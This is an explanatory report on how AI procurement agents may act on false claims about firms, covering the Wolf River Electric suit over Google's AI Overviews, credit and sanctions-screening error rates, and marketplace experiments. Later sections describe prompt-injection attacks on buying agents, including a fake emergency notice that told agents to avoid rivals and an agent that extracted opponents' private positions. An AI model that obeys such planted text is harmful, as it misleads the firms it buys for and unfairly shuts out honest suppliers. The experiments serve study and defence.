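# AI procurement agents and false claims about firms

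## What do purchasing agents read about a firm, and what can they do with it?

A procurement agent is an AI system that finds, screens, ranks, pays or drops suppliers for a company with little human input at each step. Before it deals with a counterparty (the firm on the other side of the deal), it collects reputational signals, such as scores, listings, news stories and reviews, that bear on whether the firm is honest, solvent or competent. Some of these signals are false. Credit bureaus and newspapers made mistakes about companies long before AI, but now language models write some of the false claims and software can act on them.

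Around 2 September 2024, employees of Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Isanti, Minnesota, found a machine-written claim about the company in Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results. The summary included the words "Wolf River Electric is currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General". It also listed deceptive sales practices, high-pressure tactics and hidden fees, and attributed all of it to news reports. Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), which opened the company's defamation suit against Google, quotes this wording and states that the attorney general had never sued the firm. Google cited four web pages in support. One was the attorney general's notice of a real 2022 lawsuit, which lists ten parties but not Wolf River. Another was a local news story about the same suit. According to the company, neither page mentions Wolf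 River, and the other two, a newspaper article and a customer review, contain nothing about a state lawsuit against the company.

Wolf River Electric alleges, in effect, that Google's software attached other firms' lawsuits to its name. Its amended complaint (Wolf River Electric, 2025) reproduces an Overview about a real lawsuit against another firm, Brio Energy. The Overview described Wolf River as "also a target of the lawsuit" and, in the same sentence, as not directly associated with Brio. Other searches produced different versions, including one that listed Wolf River among the lenders the attorney general sued in March 2024. The actual defendants were four lending companies, and Wolf River makes no loans. Searches for four Wolf River executives produced similar accusations against them personally.

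The company says customers read this and left. On 3 March 2025, one cancelled a $39,680 solar system, citing lawsuits that came up when he googled the firm. The next day, a prospective customer turned down a $26,400 proposal. On 5 March, a customer with a $150,000 contract raised the claims and cancelled even after the chief executive said they were false. A non-profit then dropped two projects worth $147,400 and $26,644, saying it was "pulling the plug" because of "several lawsuits in the last year". The cancelled contracts, which exclude the declined proposal, total about $364,000. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?*, a reprint of a New York Times report from November 2025, gives a total of $388,000.

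Wolf River wants far larger damages. It pleaded for more than $50,000 on each defamation count, but in a March 2025 letter it put its damages for 2024 alone at $24.7 million, and in June it estimated the total at $110 million to $210 million. All the cancellations itemised in the original complaint date from March 2025, so they don't support the figure for 2024.

Nearly all of this is still allegation. The latest reported step in the case is an order of 9 January 2026, covered in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent the suit back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed the thirty-day deadline for moving it to a federal one. He did not rule on whether Google defamed the firm or caused its losses. A Google spokesman conceded that "mistakes can happen" with new technology and said that the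 company had acted quickly to fix the problem, but the Times reported that a search that November still brought up the false lawsuit. (In a separate case a Munich court found that Google's AI summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams, according to So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*; Google will appeal, as Foo (2026), in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, reported.)

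Wolf River's customers were people, so the firm could discover the false claim and respond to it. Its sales staff learned of it by asking customers why they were leaving. One customer sent a screenshot, and another gave the chief executive a chance to answer. A sceptical reader can also check a claim, as a journalist did when ChatGPT falsely told him that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. A procurement agent might do any of these things if its designers built it to. Otherwise, it can read a false claim, lower a firm's score and move on to the next bidder without telling the firm. It can repeat this for every firm on a company's books, interpreting the same sentence the same way each time.

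### From search to decision

A hypothetical maker of industrial valves has 40 customers, each of which buys $250,000 of valves a year, for annual sales of $10 million. A current or potential customer needs valves and asks an agent to buy them.

The agent first looks for suppliers in the company's own vendor records, on marketplaces and on the open web. It then has to work out which records refer to the same firm, a task called entity resolution. This is difficult because a firm can have several names. Wolf River Electric is a trading name, and the legal entity is LTL LED, LLC. Brio Energy, the real defendant in Minnesota, also went by Pure Solar Energy and Clean Energy Educators, and according to a news story quoted in the complaint, it later renamed itself Bello and then Avolta. An agent that matches on names alone can fail to connect a lawsuit to the firm that was sued and attribute it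 to an innocent firm instead.

Next it gathers signals. These differ a great deal in what stands behind them:

- Sanctions lists identify people and companies with whom a government restricts or forbids dealings. A match will often stop a deal outright.
- Credit scores estimate how likely a firm is to pay its debts.
- Adverse media screening means searching news and the web for reports of wrongdoing by a firm or its owners.
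- Security ratings grade a firm's defences against hacking, mostly from what an outsider can observe.
- Customer reviews are cheap to write, and the agent often cannot tell who wrote them.
- AI summaries condense any of the above and may add things that none of them contained.

Results from adverse media screening deserve particular suspicion because the searches usually pair a firm's name with a word like "lawsuit" or "fraud". The web addresses in Wolf River's complaint show that searches like these ("wolf river electric lawsuit") brought up the false text. According to the complaint, Google's warning that generative AI is experimental was behind a "Show more" button, so software that copies only the visible summary would miss it. A news article may also have been written by a chatbot rather than a reporter. Dave Fanning, an Irish broadcaster who faced no charges, found his photograph on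 Microsoft's MSN portal above a story about a broadcaster facing trial for sexual misconduct. He traced the story to an Indian news site that had used a chatbot to produce it.

The agent then turns the signals into a score, either with a fixed formula or by asking a language model for an assessment. This step tends to lose the differences between signals. For example, a court judgment and a rumour can each lower the score by ten points, and a reader who sees only the total cannot tell which one did.

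Last, the agent acts. The valve maker faces agents on two sides, because it buys as well as sells. Its customers' agents decide whether to order from it. Its own suppliers' agents decide how much trade credit to give it, that is, how long it may take to pay for goods already delivered, which makes the seller a lender to the buyer. The possible actions run roughly from mild to severe:

| Action | Effect on the valve maker | How it finds out |
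|---|---|---|
| Rank it lower | It slips from second to ninth among the bidders, and the buyer's staff look only at the top five | Fewer enquiries, no reason |
| Hold an order | One customer's monthly order, about $21,000, waits during a check of the claim | A late order, perhaps a question |
| Shorten payment terms | A supplier that delivers $10,000 of castings a day cuts its credit from 60 days to 30, and the valve maker has to find $300,000 in cash | A notice of new terms |
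| Reject it | It loses a bid or fails a new customer's screening | A refusal, often without grounds |
| Terminate | It loses $250,000 a year, or 2.5% of sales | A notice, sometimes with a reason |
| Report it to others | The flag enters a shared supplier database that other customers' agents read | Other customers change their behaviour |

The order is only approximate. For a firm short of cash, the cut in credit could hurt more than losing a customer, since $300,000 is more than any one customer spends in a year. A hold, a temporary, reversible stop on one action while someone checks a claim, does little harm if the check is quick. A report to others is at the bottom because the agent that sent it cannot take back the copies.

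### How much of this runs without a person

The 2026 surveys address this question indirectly. Nearly 40% of business buyers use agentic AI in purchasing, according to Deloitte's *Agentic commerce*, which draws on surveys of more than 1,000 American buyers and suppliers. That figure covers evaluating products, configuring orders, reviewing contracts and benchmarking prices, and in most firms the agent still assists a person inside an existing process. Deloitte describes a further stage in which agents request quotations, score the replies, draw up contracts and prepare orders, while people set the criteria and handle exceptions. In the most advanced stage, the buyer's agent deals directly with the seller's.

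Few companies have gone that far. Zycus, which sells procurement software, reports on a survey of 240 senior procurement leaders in which 82% were open to letting agents negotiate purchases for them and 6% already did. Only a small minority ran purchasing autonomously from end to end. But PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as companies whose AI negotiators handle binding supplier deals at scale.

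Deloitte and Zycus both earn money from this market, which is a reason to discount the figures on appetite. The low figures for actual use are easier to believe because they go against the firms' commercial interest. *Agentic AI in Procurement* (Jain, 2026) cites an index by the consultancy The Hackett Group, which found that over three quarters of procurement executives expect significant value from agentic AI but fewer than half feel able to monitor or control it. Gartner (2026) surveyed 101 chief procurement officers in January and February and found that 36% were very confident that they could redesign roles and processes around AI. It also reported that the productivity gains so far had mostly stayed with individual workers.

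Full autonomy is rare. None of these figures covers how often an agent may hold an order, cut credit or drop a supplier on its own authority, and nobody outside the companies knows.

Human approval may also protect a slandered firm less than it seems to. The manager who signs off on a purchase is there to protect the company from a bad one, and sees only the bidders that the agent put forward. If the agent moved the valve maker from second place to ninth and left it off that list, the manager would see nothing to question.

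### Where false signals come from

How a false signal can be exposed depends largely on how it arose. In cases of mistaken identity, a true record is attached to the wrong firm, as Wolf River alleges happened with the Minnesota lawsuits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) mentions another American suit of this type, Battle v. Microsoft, over AI output that merged documents about two similarly named people. Comparing registration numbers or addresses will often catch this error. It won't catch a stale record, which is about the right firm but out of date, such as a tax debt that the valve maker paid off three years ago or a lapsed certificate that it has since renewed.

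A language model can also fabricate claims about a firm. The Overviews about Wolf River gave details of the imaginary lawsuit, including improper grid connections and malfunctioning panels. People tend to take detail as a sign that someone has investigated, but a language model can produce it just as easily for a false claim, so detail is much weaker evidence here.

Some false claims are harder to spot because they overstate something true. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Sergii Grybniak of fraud in a sale of crypto tokens. A federal court found that he had failed to register the sale but left the fraud allegations undecided, and he then settled without admitting or denying them. He is now suing Google and X, alleging that their AI output presented fraud as a federal court's finding. The Volokh Conspiracy concludes that the output seems right about the SEC but wrong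 about the court. An agent that followed the citation would find a real case against Grybniak, and would have to read closely to notice that the court had not ruled on fraud. People who write about such cases also overstate. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that none of the pages Google cited mentioned Wolf River. The company itself claims this about only two of the pages, and one page on PPC Land's list was a customer's review of Wolf River.

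Some false signals are deliberate. A hoaxer invents a story for profit or mischief, for example by forging a press release. A rival spreads a smear to win business, and can do so by repeating an existing story. Wolf River's chief executive, Vladimir Marchenko, told the Times that some competitors raise the attorney general story with potential clients.

False praise, such as bought reviews or a forged certificate, can instead lift a bad supplier up the ranking, which harms the buyer and every honest firm that the supplier displaces. AI purchasing agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text that a model mistakes for an instruction. In a negotiation contest run by MIT researchers and described by PYMNTS, one AI agent used prompt injection to get its opponents to reveal their private positions. A supplier could plant such text on its own website.

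One claim can spread across several of these sources. In February 2025 a Reddit user wrote that Wolf River was "also being sued by the MN attorney general", and the company alleges that the post relied on Google's text. Some of the Overviews also advised readers to complain to the attorney general, and Wolf River says that several customers did. Those complaints are genuine documents, so an agent searching for complaints against the firm could find them and count them as confirmation of the claim that prompted them.

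### How much one report should count

A false positive is a clean firm that a screen wrongly flags as having a problem. How many of them a signal produces depends partly on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

Bayes' rule gives the effect of the evidence on the odds that the claim is true:

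posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

Suppose an AI summary reports that a state attorney general has sued the valve maker for faking pressure-test certificates. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that one supplier in 100 faces such a suit, that AI summaries mention the suit for 60% of the firms that face one, and that they wrongly mention one for 2% of the firms that don't. The prior odds are 1 to 99, and the likelihood ratio is 60% ÷ 2%, or 30. The posterior odds are 30 to 99, so the probability that the suit is real is 30/129, or about 23%.

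Counting firms gives the same result. Among 10,000 suppliers, 100 face a suit, and the summaries flag 60 of them. The other 9,900 are clean, but the summaries flag 198 of those. So 198 of the 258 flagged firms, or 77%, are false positives, even though the summaries are correct for 98% of clean firms. A 23% chance of forged test certificates is ample reason to check the primary record (the document that settles the claim), which here is the court docket, but a poor reason to end a $250,000 account.

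The likelihood ratio also varies from firm to firm. A company with a common name gets more misdirected records than one with a rare name, so the same hit is weaker evidence against it. An accusation that appears during a contested bid is also weaker evidence, because a rival has a motive to spread it whether or not it is true. A post that only repeats an AI summary adds almost no evidence once the agent has read the summary, because the post could appear just as easily if the lawsuit did not exist.

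The answer depends most on the rate of false mentions. If AI summaries invented a lawsuit for 0.1% of clean firms, the likelihood ratio would be 600 and the probability that the valve maker had a real problem would be about 86%. If they invented one for 10% of clean firms, the ratio would be 6 and the probability would be under 6%.

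## How often are credit files and screening lists wrong?

The valve maker example uses invented error rates. Researchers have measured real error rates for people's credit files and for software that compares names with sanctions lists, and two well-documented failures led to court cases. There is less data on companies.

### Credit files

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made the fullest measurement of the accuracy of consumer credit reports, in a study that Congress ordered. It delivered its main results in December 2012 and published them in 2013. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) covers the method, the results and a one-year follow-up.

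The three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, supplied a random sample of 174,680 consumers, and the FTC mailed invitations to people in the sample in ten waves. Pilot studies had shown that people with low credit scores were less likely to take part and more likely to have errors in their files. The FTC therefore sent them proportionally more invitations and offered them $75 instead of $25. Even so, only 2.2% of those invited from the lowest score band took part, compared with 6.7% near the top. The 1,001 participants resembled the sample in credit score, age, sex and region.

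Each participant in the FTC's study went through all three of their credit reports by phone with a study associate. If they found a mistake in information that affects a FICO score, the score most American lenders use, the associate drafted a letter that did not mention the study, and the participant sent it to the bureau as an ordinary dispute. At least eight weeks later, the associates obtained the reports again. If the bureau had changed a disputed item, the FTC counted it as a confirmed error, and Fair Isaac, which produces the FICO score, calculated the effect on the participant's score.

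| Result | People | Share of the 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed a possible error that could affect their score | 262 | 26% |
| A bureau changed at least one report | 206 | 21% |
| Their score changed | 129 | 13% |
| They moved to a better credit tier | 52 | 5% |

More than half of the 129 score changes were under 20 points. The 5% matters most to a lender, because a borrower in a better tier may get better loan terms. That figure is a share of people, each of whom has three reports. About 2.2% of individual reports had an error large enough to raise the price of credit.

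The true error rate could be higher or lower than 21%. US law requires bureaus to delete items they cannot verify, so some of the changes may have removed true information. But 56 people disputed something and got no change, and another 109 got only some of the changes they asked for. A year later, interviewers reached 121 people with unresolved disputes, of whom 37 now accepted the bureau's version and 84 still thought at least one item was wrong. The method also depends on people noticing errors and wanting to fix them, and few would report a default missing from their own file. That probably explains why 120 of the 129 scores went up and only nine went down.

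In over 80% of the disputes about debts in collection, the participant said the debt belonged to someone else. For ordinary accounts such as credit cards, the figure was about 35%. Bureaus link records by name, address, birth date and Social Security number, and will accept a record with a different Social Security number if the other details match well enough.

It is harder to say whether accuracy has improved since then, because the FTC did not repeat the main measurement in its follow-up. The follow-up did find that corrections usually lasted. Of 202 people with corrected reports, two had a deleted item reappear within a year. By 2015 the bureaus' trade association had also rebuilt the system that passes disputes to lenders, so that lenders could see the documents consumers sent in. The FTC expected this and other changes to help.

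None of these percentages carries over directly to companies. The FTC's method relies on people who know their own debts and can use the consumer dispute process. A company's file may contain payment reports from dozens of suppliers about several trading names, and no single employee may be able to recognise every entry. The FTC has also taken action against Dun & Bradstreet, which keeps credit files on businesses, but that case does not provide an error rate. Business files probably contain misattributed debts too, since firms change names and share them, but any estimate of how many would be a guess.

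### First name, last name, nothing else

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, and merchants who deal with them risk harsh fines. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020), TransUnion responded by creating a product that used a vendor's software to compare consumers' names with the list. If a consumer's first and last names matched those of someone on it, TransUnion put an alert on the credit report calling the consumer a "potential match". It compared no other data, not even dates of birth. It could have run more accurate searches, and another federal appeals court had warned it in 2010 that this practice broke the law.

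Sergio Ramirez sued on behalf of a class of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. Over seven months, TransUnion gave the reports of 1,853 of them to outside businesses. It did not give the files of the other 6,332 to third parties in that time, according to the Constitutional Law Reporter (2021). A jury awarded the class more than $60 million, and the appeals court approved about $40 million.

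The US Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) reversed that judgment. The 1,853 could sue over TransUnion's careless matching because other businesses had received the alerts. The rest could not, and the Court compared them to someone whose enemy writes a defamatory letter but leaves it in a drawer. It gave little weight to "potential match" being technically true, since calling someone a potential terrorist does much the same harm as calling them a terrorist. This reasoning applies with some force to a procurement agent that takes ten points off a firm's score for any hit, because the deduction is the same whether the match is potential or confirmed.

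The Court also declined to treat the handling of the other files by TransUnion's staff and mailing contractors as publication, partly because there was no evidence that anyone had read the files rather than just processed them. It did not have to decide how the law treats a false alert that a customer's software receives but no person reads.

Calculating a rate from the 8,185 alerts would require knowing how many files TransUnion compared with the list.

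### Finsbury Park Mosque

World-Check, a subscription database that banks use to assess customers, correctly identified Finsbury Park Mosque in north London but mislabelled it. The database, then owned by Thomson Reuters, listed the mosque under "Terrorism" and alleged grounds to suspect continued connections to terrorism. The mosque had once been notorious, but its managers had run it lawfully since 2005, as the media-law blog Inforrm (2017) reported.

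HSBC withdrew the mosque's banking facilities in 2014, nine years after that change. Middle East Eye's *UK mosque wins apology over 'terrorism' database listing* attributes the decision to the World-Check entry. Several other banks then refused the mosque as a customer. In February 2017 Thomson Reuters apologised in the High Court, admitted the category was wrong and agreed to pay £10,000 in damages plus legal costs, according to The Baron's *Thomson Reuters agrees to pay damages to mosque over false 'terrorism' allegation* (2017).

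The profile was about this mosque, but its label was weakly supported. Better name matching would not have helped, because a bank that checked the name and address would have confirmed the match and closed the account with more confidence. World-Check relied largely on open sources, and Middle East Eye's *London mosque case exposes pitfalls of 'terror list' database* reports that these included Wikipedia. A bank that looked only at the category could not see that.

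One settlement is not enough to estimate the error rate of the whole database. The mosque's lawyer thought the settlement could lead to hundreds more claims, though he had an interest in saying so.

### Tests of screening software

"False-positive rate" can mean either the share of clean firms that a screen flags or the share of flags that are wrong. A screen can do well on the first measure and very poorly on the second, and people who quote a single figure often don't say which they mean.

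*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) describes almost all sanctions-screening alerts at banks as false positives. A bank compares hundreds of thousands of customers with thousands of listed people, many of whom have common names, several aliases and more than one spelling in the Latin alphabet.

OpenSanctions, which merges sanctions lists and other watchlists into one database, employs analysts to decide whether two similar records describe the same person or firm. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) turns 755,540 labelled pairs from that work into a test for matching software. OpenSanctions' own rule-based matcher wrongly joined 14.1% of all the pairs it was tested on. Only about 23% of the pairs described different entities, so the matcher joined about 62% of the pairs it should have kept apart. One such pair was two men called Khalid Mehmood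 on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They have different fathers, home towns and national identity numbers, but the matcher gave them a match score of 0.98 out of 1.

These are deliberately hard cases, since an earlier step had removed pairs with nothing in common. The matcher is also set to catch nearly every true match and leave analysts to weed out the false ones. Language models wrongly joined far fewer pairs of different entities. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, joined about 4% of these pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 joined under 3% but missed about 8% of the true matches. Companies have since released stronger models.

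In the same data, 49% of the candidate pairs of companies and other organisations were different entities, compared with 28% of the candidate pairs of people. So at least with this way of picking candidates, a resemblance between two company records was weaker evidence of a match than a resemblance between two personal records. The standard prompt in the test also told models to treat two records as the same entity unless they found a conflict between them. That is sensible when both records are full, but a small supplier's record might hold little more than a name and a country, so a model may find no conflict even when the two suppliers are different.

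In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (2025), Jeffrey Allen and Max Hatfield, of the US Federal Reserve's staff, compared language models with fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two strings of letters are. They took 689 organisation names and street addresses from the OFAC sanctions lists and tested each against four variants, from identical to clearly different. On average, the larger models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and detected 11% more true matches. They were also more than 10,000 times slower, although sending them only the doubtful cases nearly halved the running time.

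The 92% is a reduction compared with fuzzy matching, on a test set with many deliberate near-misses. GPT-4o generated those near-misses, and the test counts each one as a different organisation. For example, it treats "Mellot Insurance Corp." and Mellat Insurance Company as different organisations. In a live search, "Mellot" might be a typing error, and the model would have no answer key. All the records came from ten countries that use the Latin alphabet.

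Huyut's own experiment is closer to a bank's working process. He created 12,200 fictional customer records, basing 1,200 on people on the UK or EU sanctions lists, with altered spellings and dates. The other 11,000 represented innocent customers, and a name search flagged 1,653 of them. Three language models that a bank could run on its own computers then decided, under a written policy, which alerts to clear and which to send to an investigator. He compared the models with a simple rule that cleared an alert only when the dates of birth conflicted.

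| Second step after the name search | Innocent customers still flagged (of 1,653) | Listed people wrongly cleared (of 1,097) |
|---|---|---|
| None: every alert goes to an investigator | 1,653 | 0 |
| Date-of-birth rule | 298 | 0 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 206 | 21 |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 86 | 24 |
| gemma-4-31b | 7 | 17 |

The last column leaves out 21 customers whom Huyut had built incorrectly. He found the mistake because the date rule should have been perfect on his data, but with these customers included it appeared to miss listed people too. All three models passed a safety test he had registered in advance when these customers were included, but none passed when they were left out.

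The models erred in different ways. One treated small differences in dates as conflicts, contrary to the policy. The qwen model assessed the name and date correctly in 17 of its 24 misses but still cleared the alert. A supervisor who read only its explanations in those cases would have found nothing wrong with them.

Evidence on adverse media screening is weaker. In *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026) built an agent that searches the web for a person's name, reads the top ten results and scores the risk of doing business with that person from 0 to 1. Across three language models, average scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.86 for people under US sanctions and from 0.015 to 0.029 for presumably clean people. The average was only about 0.17 for people on regulators' watchlists, many of whom were there because of fines, bans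 or investor warnings.

The low average for clean people is encouraging, but it isn't a false-positive rate. An average of 0.029 could mean that everyone scored 0.029, or that 97 people in 100 scored zero and the other three scored close to 1. The clean people were also prolific computer scientists, whose top ten results are likely to be about their research. A valve maker with a two-page website has far less written about it, so a namesake's fraud trial is more likely to appear in its top ten. The agent's identity question is whether a document describes "a person named" so-and-so, which is also true of a document about a namesake.

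### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a company screens 10,000 suppliers, 1% of which have a serious problem, and the screen catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Suppliers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Serious problem | 100 | 90 |
| Clean | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags (15.4%) are right. The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by the likelihood ratio of 18 (90% ÷ 5%) gives posterior odds of 18 to 99, and 18 ÷ (18 + 99) is 15.4%.

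Making the screen more sensitive barely changes this. If it caught all 100 bad suppliers, 16.8% of its flags would be right. The rarity of the problem matters far more. If one supplier in 1,000 had a serious problem, fewer than 2% of the original screen's flags would be right. True sanctions matches are even rarer for most companies, so nearly all of the alerts banks get are false.

### Taking the reviewer away

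Whether a 5% rate of wrong flags is tolerable depends on what happens after the flag. Suppose a reviewer spends half an hour on each of the 585 flags, upholds all the correct ones and mistakenly upholds one in twenty of the others. The work takes about 290 hours, and about 25 clean suppliers lose the business. If the agent uses the same screen but rejects every flagged supplier without review, the company saves the 290 hours and rejects 495 clean suppliers.

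Companies often choose a screen's settings on the assumption that someone will review the results. OpenSanctions set its matcher's threshold low because missing a true match is serious, while an analyst can quickly dismiss a false one. If an agent uses the same threshold without an analyst, it rejects a firm each time it gets a false match. Raising the threshold would reduce false matches, but in Allen and Hatfield's tests it also made fuzzy matching miss many more true ones.

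Repeated screening increases the number of suppliers wrongly flagged. If the screen ran every month and its errors were independent each time, 46% of clean suppliers would be wrongly flagged at least once within a year. The real share is lower because errors tend to recur for the same firms. A firm that shares a name with a fraudster will probably be wrongly flagged every month, while a firm with a distinctive name never is.

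If an agent rejects flagged suppliers without human review, the company also loses its way of learning how often the screen is wrong. When a reviewer clears a flag, that leaves a record of the screen's mistake, and enough of those records would show its error rate. Without review, the company's data doesn't distinguish the honest firms it rejected from the dishonest ones.

A second model could take over some of the reviewer's work. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) argues that false positives become cheap "if a human never has to read them". In Huyut's experiment, the models cleared between 87.5% and 99.6% of the innocent customers whom the name search had flagged. If a model did as well with the 495 clean suppliers, between 2 and 62 of them would still face rejection, which is a large improvement and might beat a tired reviewer. But Huyut's innocent customers differed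 from the listed people in a birth date or a surname, and the model had both records. Finsbury Park Mosque was correctly identified but falsely labelled, so a model that only compared the two records would have upheld the label.

From July 2027 the European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation will require "meaningful human intervention" when banks and other covered businesses use automated systems to decide whether to take on, refuse or keep a customer. It does not cover an ordinary manufacturer choosing where to buy valves. Even at a bank, it matters which decisions a person reviews. Huyut recommends that reviewers sample the alerts a model has cleared, because letting a sanctioned customer through breaks the law. That is good advice for a bank whose investigators already look at everything the model escalates. But if an agent treats an escalation as a rejection, that sample would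 contain none of the firms it had wrongly turned away.

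## Do AI buying agents act on false claims about sellers?

A false claim harms a supplier only if a person or an agent acts on it. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a procurement agent reads a false accusation against an established industrial supplier it already uses. The nearest evidence comes from simulated shops and from AI agents that trade shares, and it is mixed. In a simulated restaurant market, one 2025 model almost completely ignored sellers' lies. A later version of the same model, trading shares, changed its decision in nearly half of the trials after reading invented headlines.

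### A simulated restaurant market

For *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), almost all of them at Microsoft, built a market in which AI agents act for both customers and businesses. In the first version, the businesses are Mexican restaurants. A customer agent receives a request in ordinary language for one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating or live music. It can search the listings, message businesses, receive their offers and pay for one. A business agent answers questions about its menu and makes offers. A second version replaces the restaurants with contractors. The smaller market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger has 100 customers and 300 businesses. All the customers and businesses are synthetic, so the researchers can work out the best available purchase for each customer.

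Each purchase earns the customer a score:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes every dish and the restaurant has every amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the dishes. If the dishes cost $20 on average, the value is $40, and a suitable restaurant that charges $18 gives a utility of $22. A restaurant with the same price but without the requested outdoor seating gives −$18, because the customer has paid for a meal that doesn't meet the request. The agent's instructions are to find a business that meets every requirement at the lowest price.

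With a search tool that always returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility. Ordinary search gave worse results. When it returned 100 businesses instead of three, total utility fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, by 44% for GPT-5 (on a minimal reasoning setting) and by 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many the search returned. Before contacting a business, they had little information about it beyond its name and its description of itself.

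### Lies in the listings

Bansal and colleagues put five kinds of manipulation into these descriptions and compared each with an honest version. Two were false boasts, one about awards and certifications and the other about popularity, with made-up reviews. One was a false warning about food poisoning at nearby restaurants. The other two were prompt injections. The basic one was an instruction to customer agents to choose the business, and the strong one was a fake emergency notice with instructions to avoid its rivals. The researchers measured the average number of payments the manipulative business received, out of a possible three.

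| Customer agent's model | False boasts and warnings | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Payments stayed low, mostly under 1 | Payments stayed low, mostly under 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Payments stayed low, mostly under 1 | The strong version raised payments to 1.6 in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Payments rose | Often took every payment |
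| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Payments rose, especially for fake credentials and popularity | Often took every payment |

Another small model, Qwen3-14B, completed too few purchases to support much of a conclusion. GPT-4o is a commercial model from 2024, unlike the other two weak models, which are small models that anyone can download.

The false warnings are the closest of these conditions to a smear against a supplier, but they are also among the least informative. Bansal and colleagues discuss them together with the false boasts, which were fake credentials and fake popularity, and report that the stronger models resisted all three. They say that both boasts worked on the two small models, but don't mention the warnings there. The warnings may therefore have been weaker than the boasts, but the description isn't enough to establish this.

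A real accusation may also do more damage than these warnings did. The warning appeared in a competitor's advertisement, where it would be about as likely to appear if it were false as if it were true, so an agent should ignore it. The same accusation in a news report or database entry would deserve more weight, and an agent that rightly ignored the advertisement might wrongly trust the report. The warning also didn't name a particular restaurant.

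The experiment's measure can also miss the effect of a lie. Suppose a customer agent reads a lie about restaurant B in restaurant A's listing, avoids B and buys from restaurant C. B loses a sale because of the lie, but the experiment would record no effect because payments to A haven't changed. Counting the accused restaurant's lost sales would have caught this.

The strong prompt injection included claims that a named rival had closed because of an outbreak and that other restaurants were under investigation, but it also included an order not to contact them. GPT-4o may have moved its payments because of the order, the claims, or both.

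### The first offer usually wins

All the models strongly favoured whichever offer arrived first. They accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed, but when GPT-4.1 chose contractors, it accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

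Customers lost nothing by this if the offers were equally good, as the businesses were in a companion test of list order. But an agent that pays before the second offer arrives has not compared offers and has, at most, checked that the first was acceptable.

If the agent hardly compares offers, a false claim that makes a firm look slightly worse than its competitors may not matter much, and a fast reply could make up for it. But the firm loses the sale if the claim stops the agent from contacting it at all. In the valve maker's case, a false claim would do most of its harm during the early screening, before anyone has asked for a price.

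The tendency to take the first acceptable offer also makes Sonnet 4.5's near-immunity to manipulation harder to interpret. A model that does this could appear to resist persuasion because it gives little weight to anything that might persuade it. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o accepted first offers just as quickly and still fell for the manipulations. The experiment doesn't show whether an agent recognised a lie or never used the information.

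### Ratings, badges and position

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested single purchases from a mock online shop. They showed three models pages of products, shuffled the products' positions, varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and attached badges at random. Each model made between 3,700 and 4,000 choices. Because the badges were random, better products were no more likely to have them, so the researchers could estimate a badge's effect directly.

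The table shows what happens to a product the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The second row applies the researchers' estimated coefficients in the other direction, to a lower rating.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating rises by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Rating falls by 0.1 | 6.4% | 4.6% | 6.1% |
| Shop adds an "overall pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
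| Shop adds a "sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

If the valve maker had 50 reviews averaging 4.6, two false one-star reviews would lower the average to 4.46. By these estimates, it would then lose roughly half its sales through such agents, more with GPT-4.1 and less with the other two. The estimates come from household goods such as toothpaste and mousepads, and an industrial buyer would probably care less about star ratings. But the agents could not check whether the reviews were genuine, and an industrial agent that takes a vendor score from a data provider may be unable to check that score either.

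Some evidence suggests that firms use AI to write false reviews of competitors. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) compares reviews on one platform before and after cheaper, more efficient language models became available. In the seven days afterwards, ratings in unverified reviews fell relative to those in verified reviews. The researchers think firms were probably using AI to attack competitors rather than to praise themselves. The data fit that explanation, but it is an inference from the ratings, which don't show how many of the platform's reviews AI wrote.

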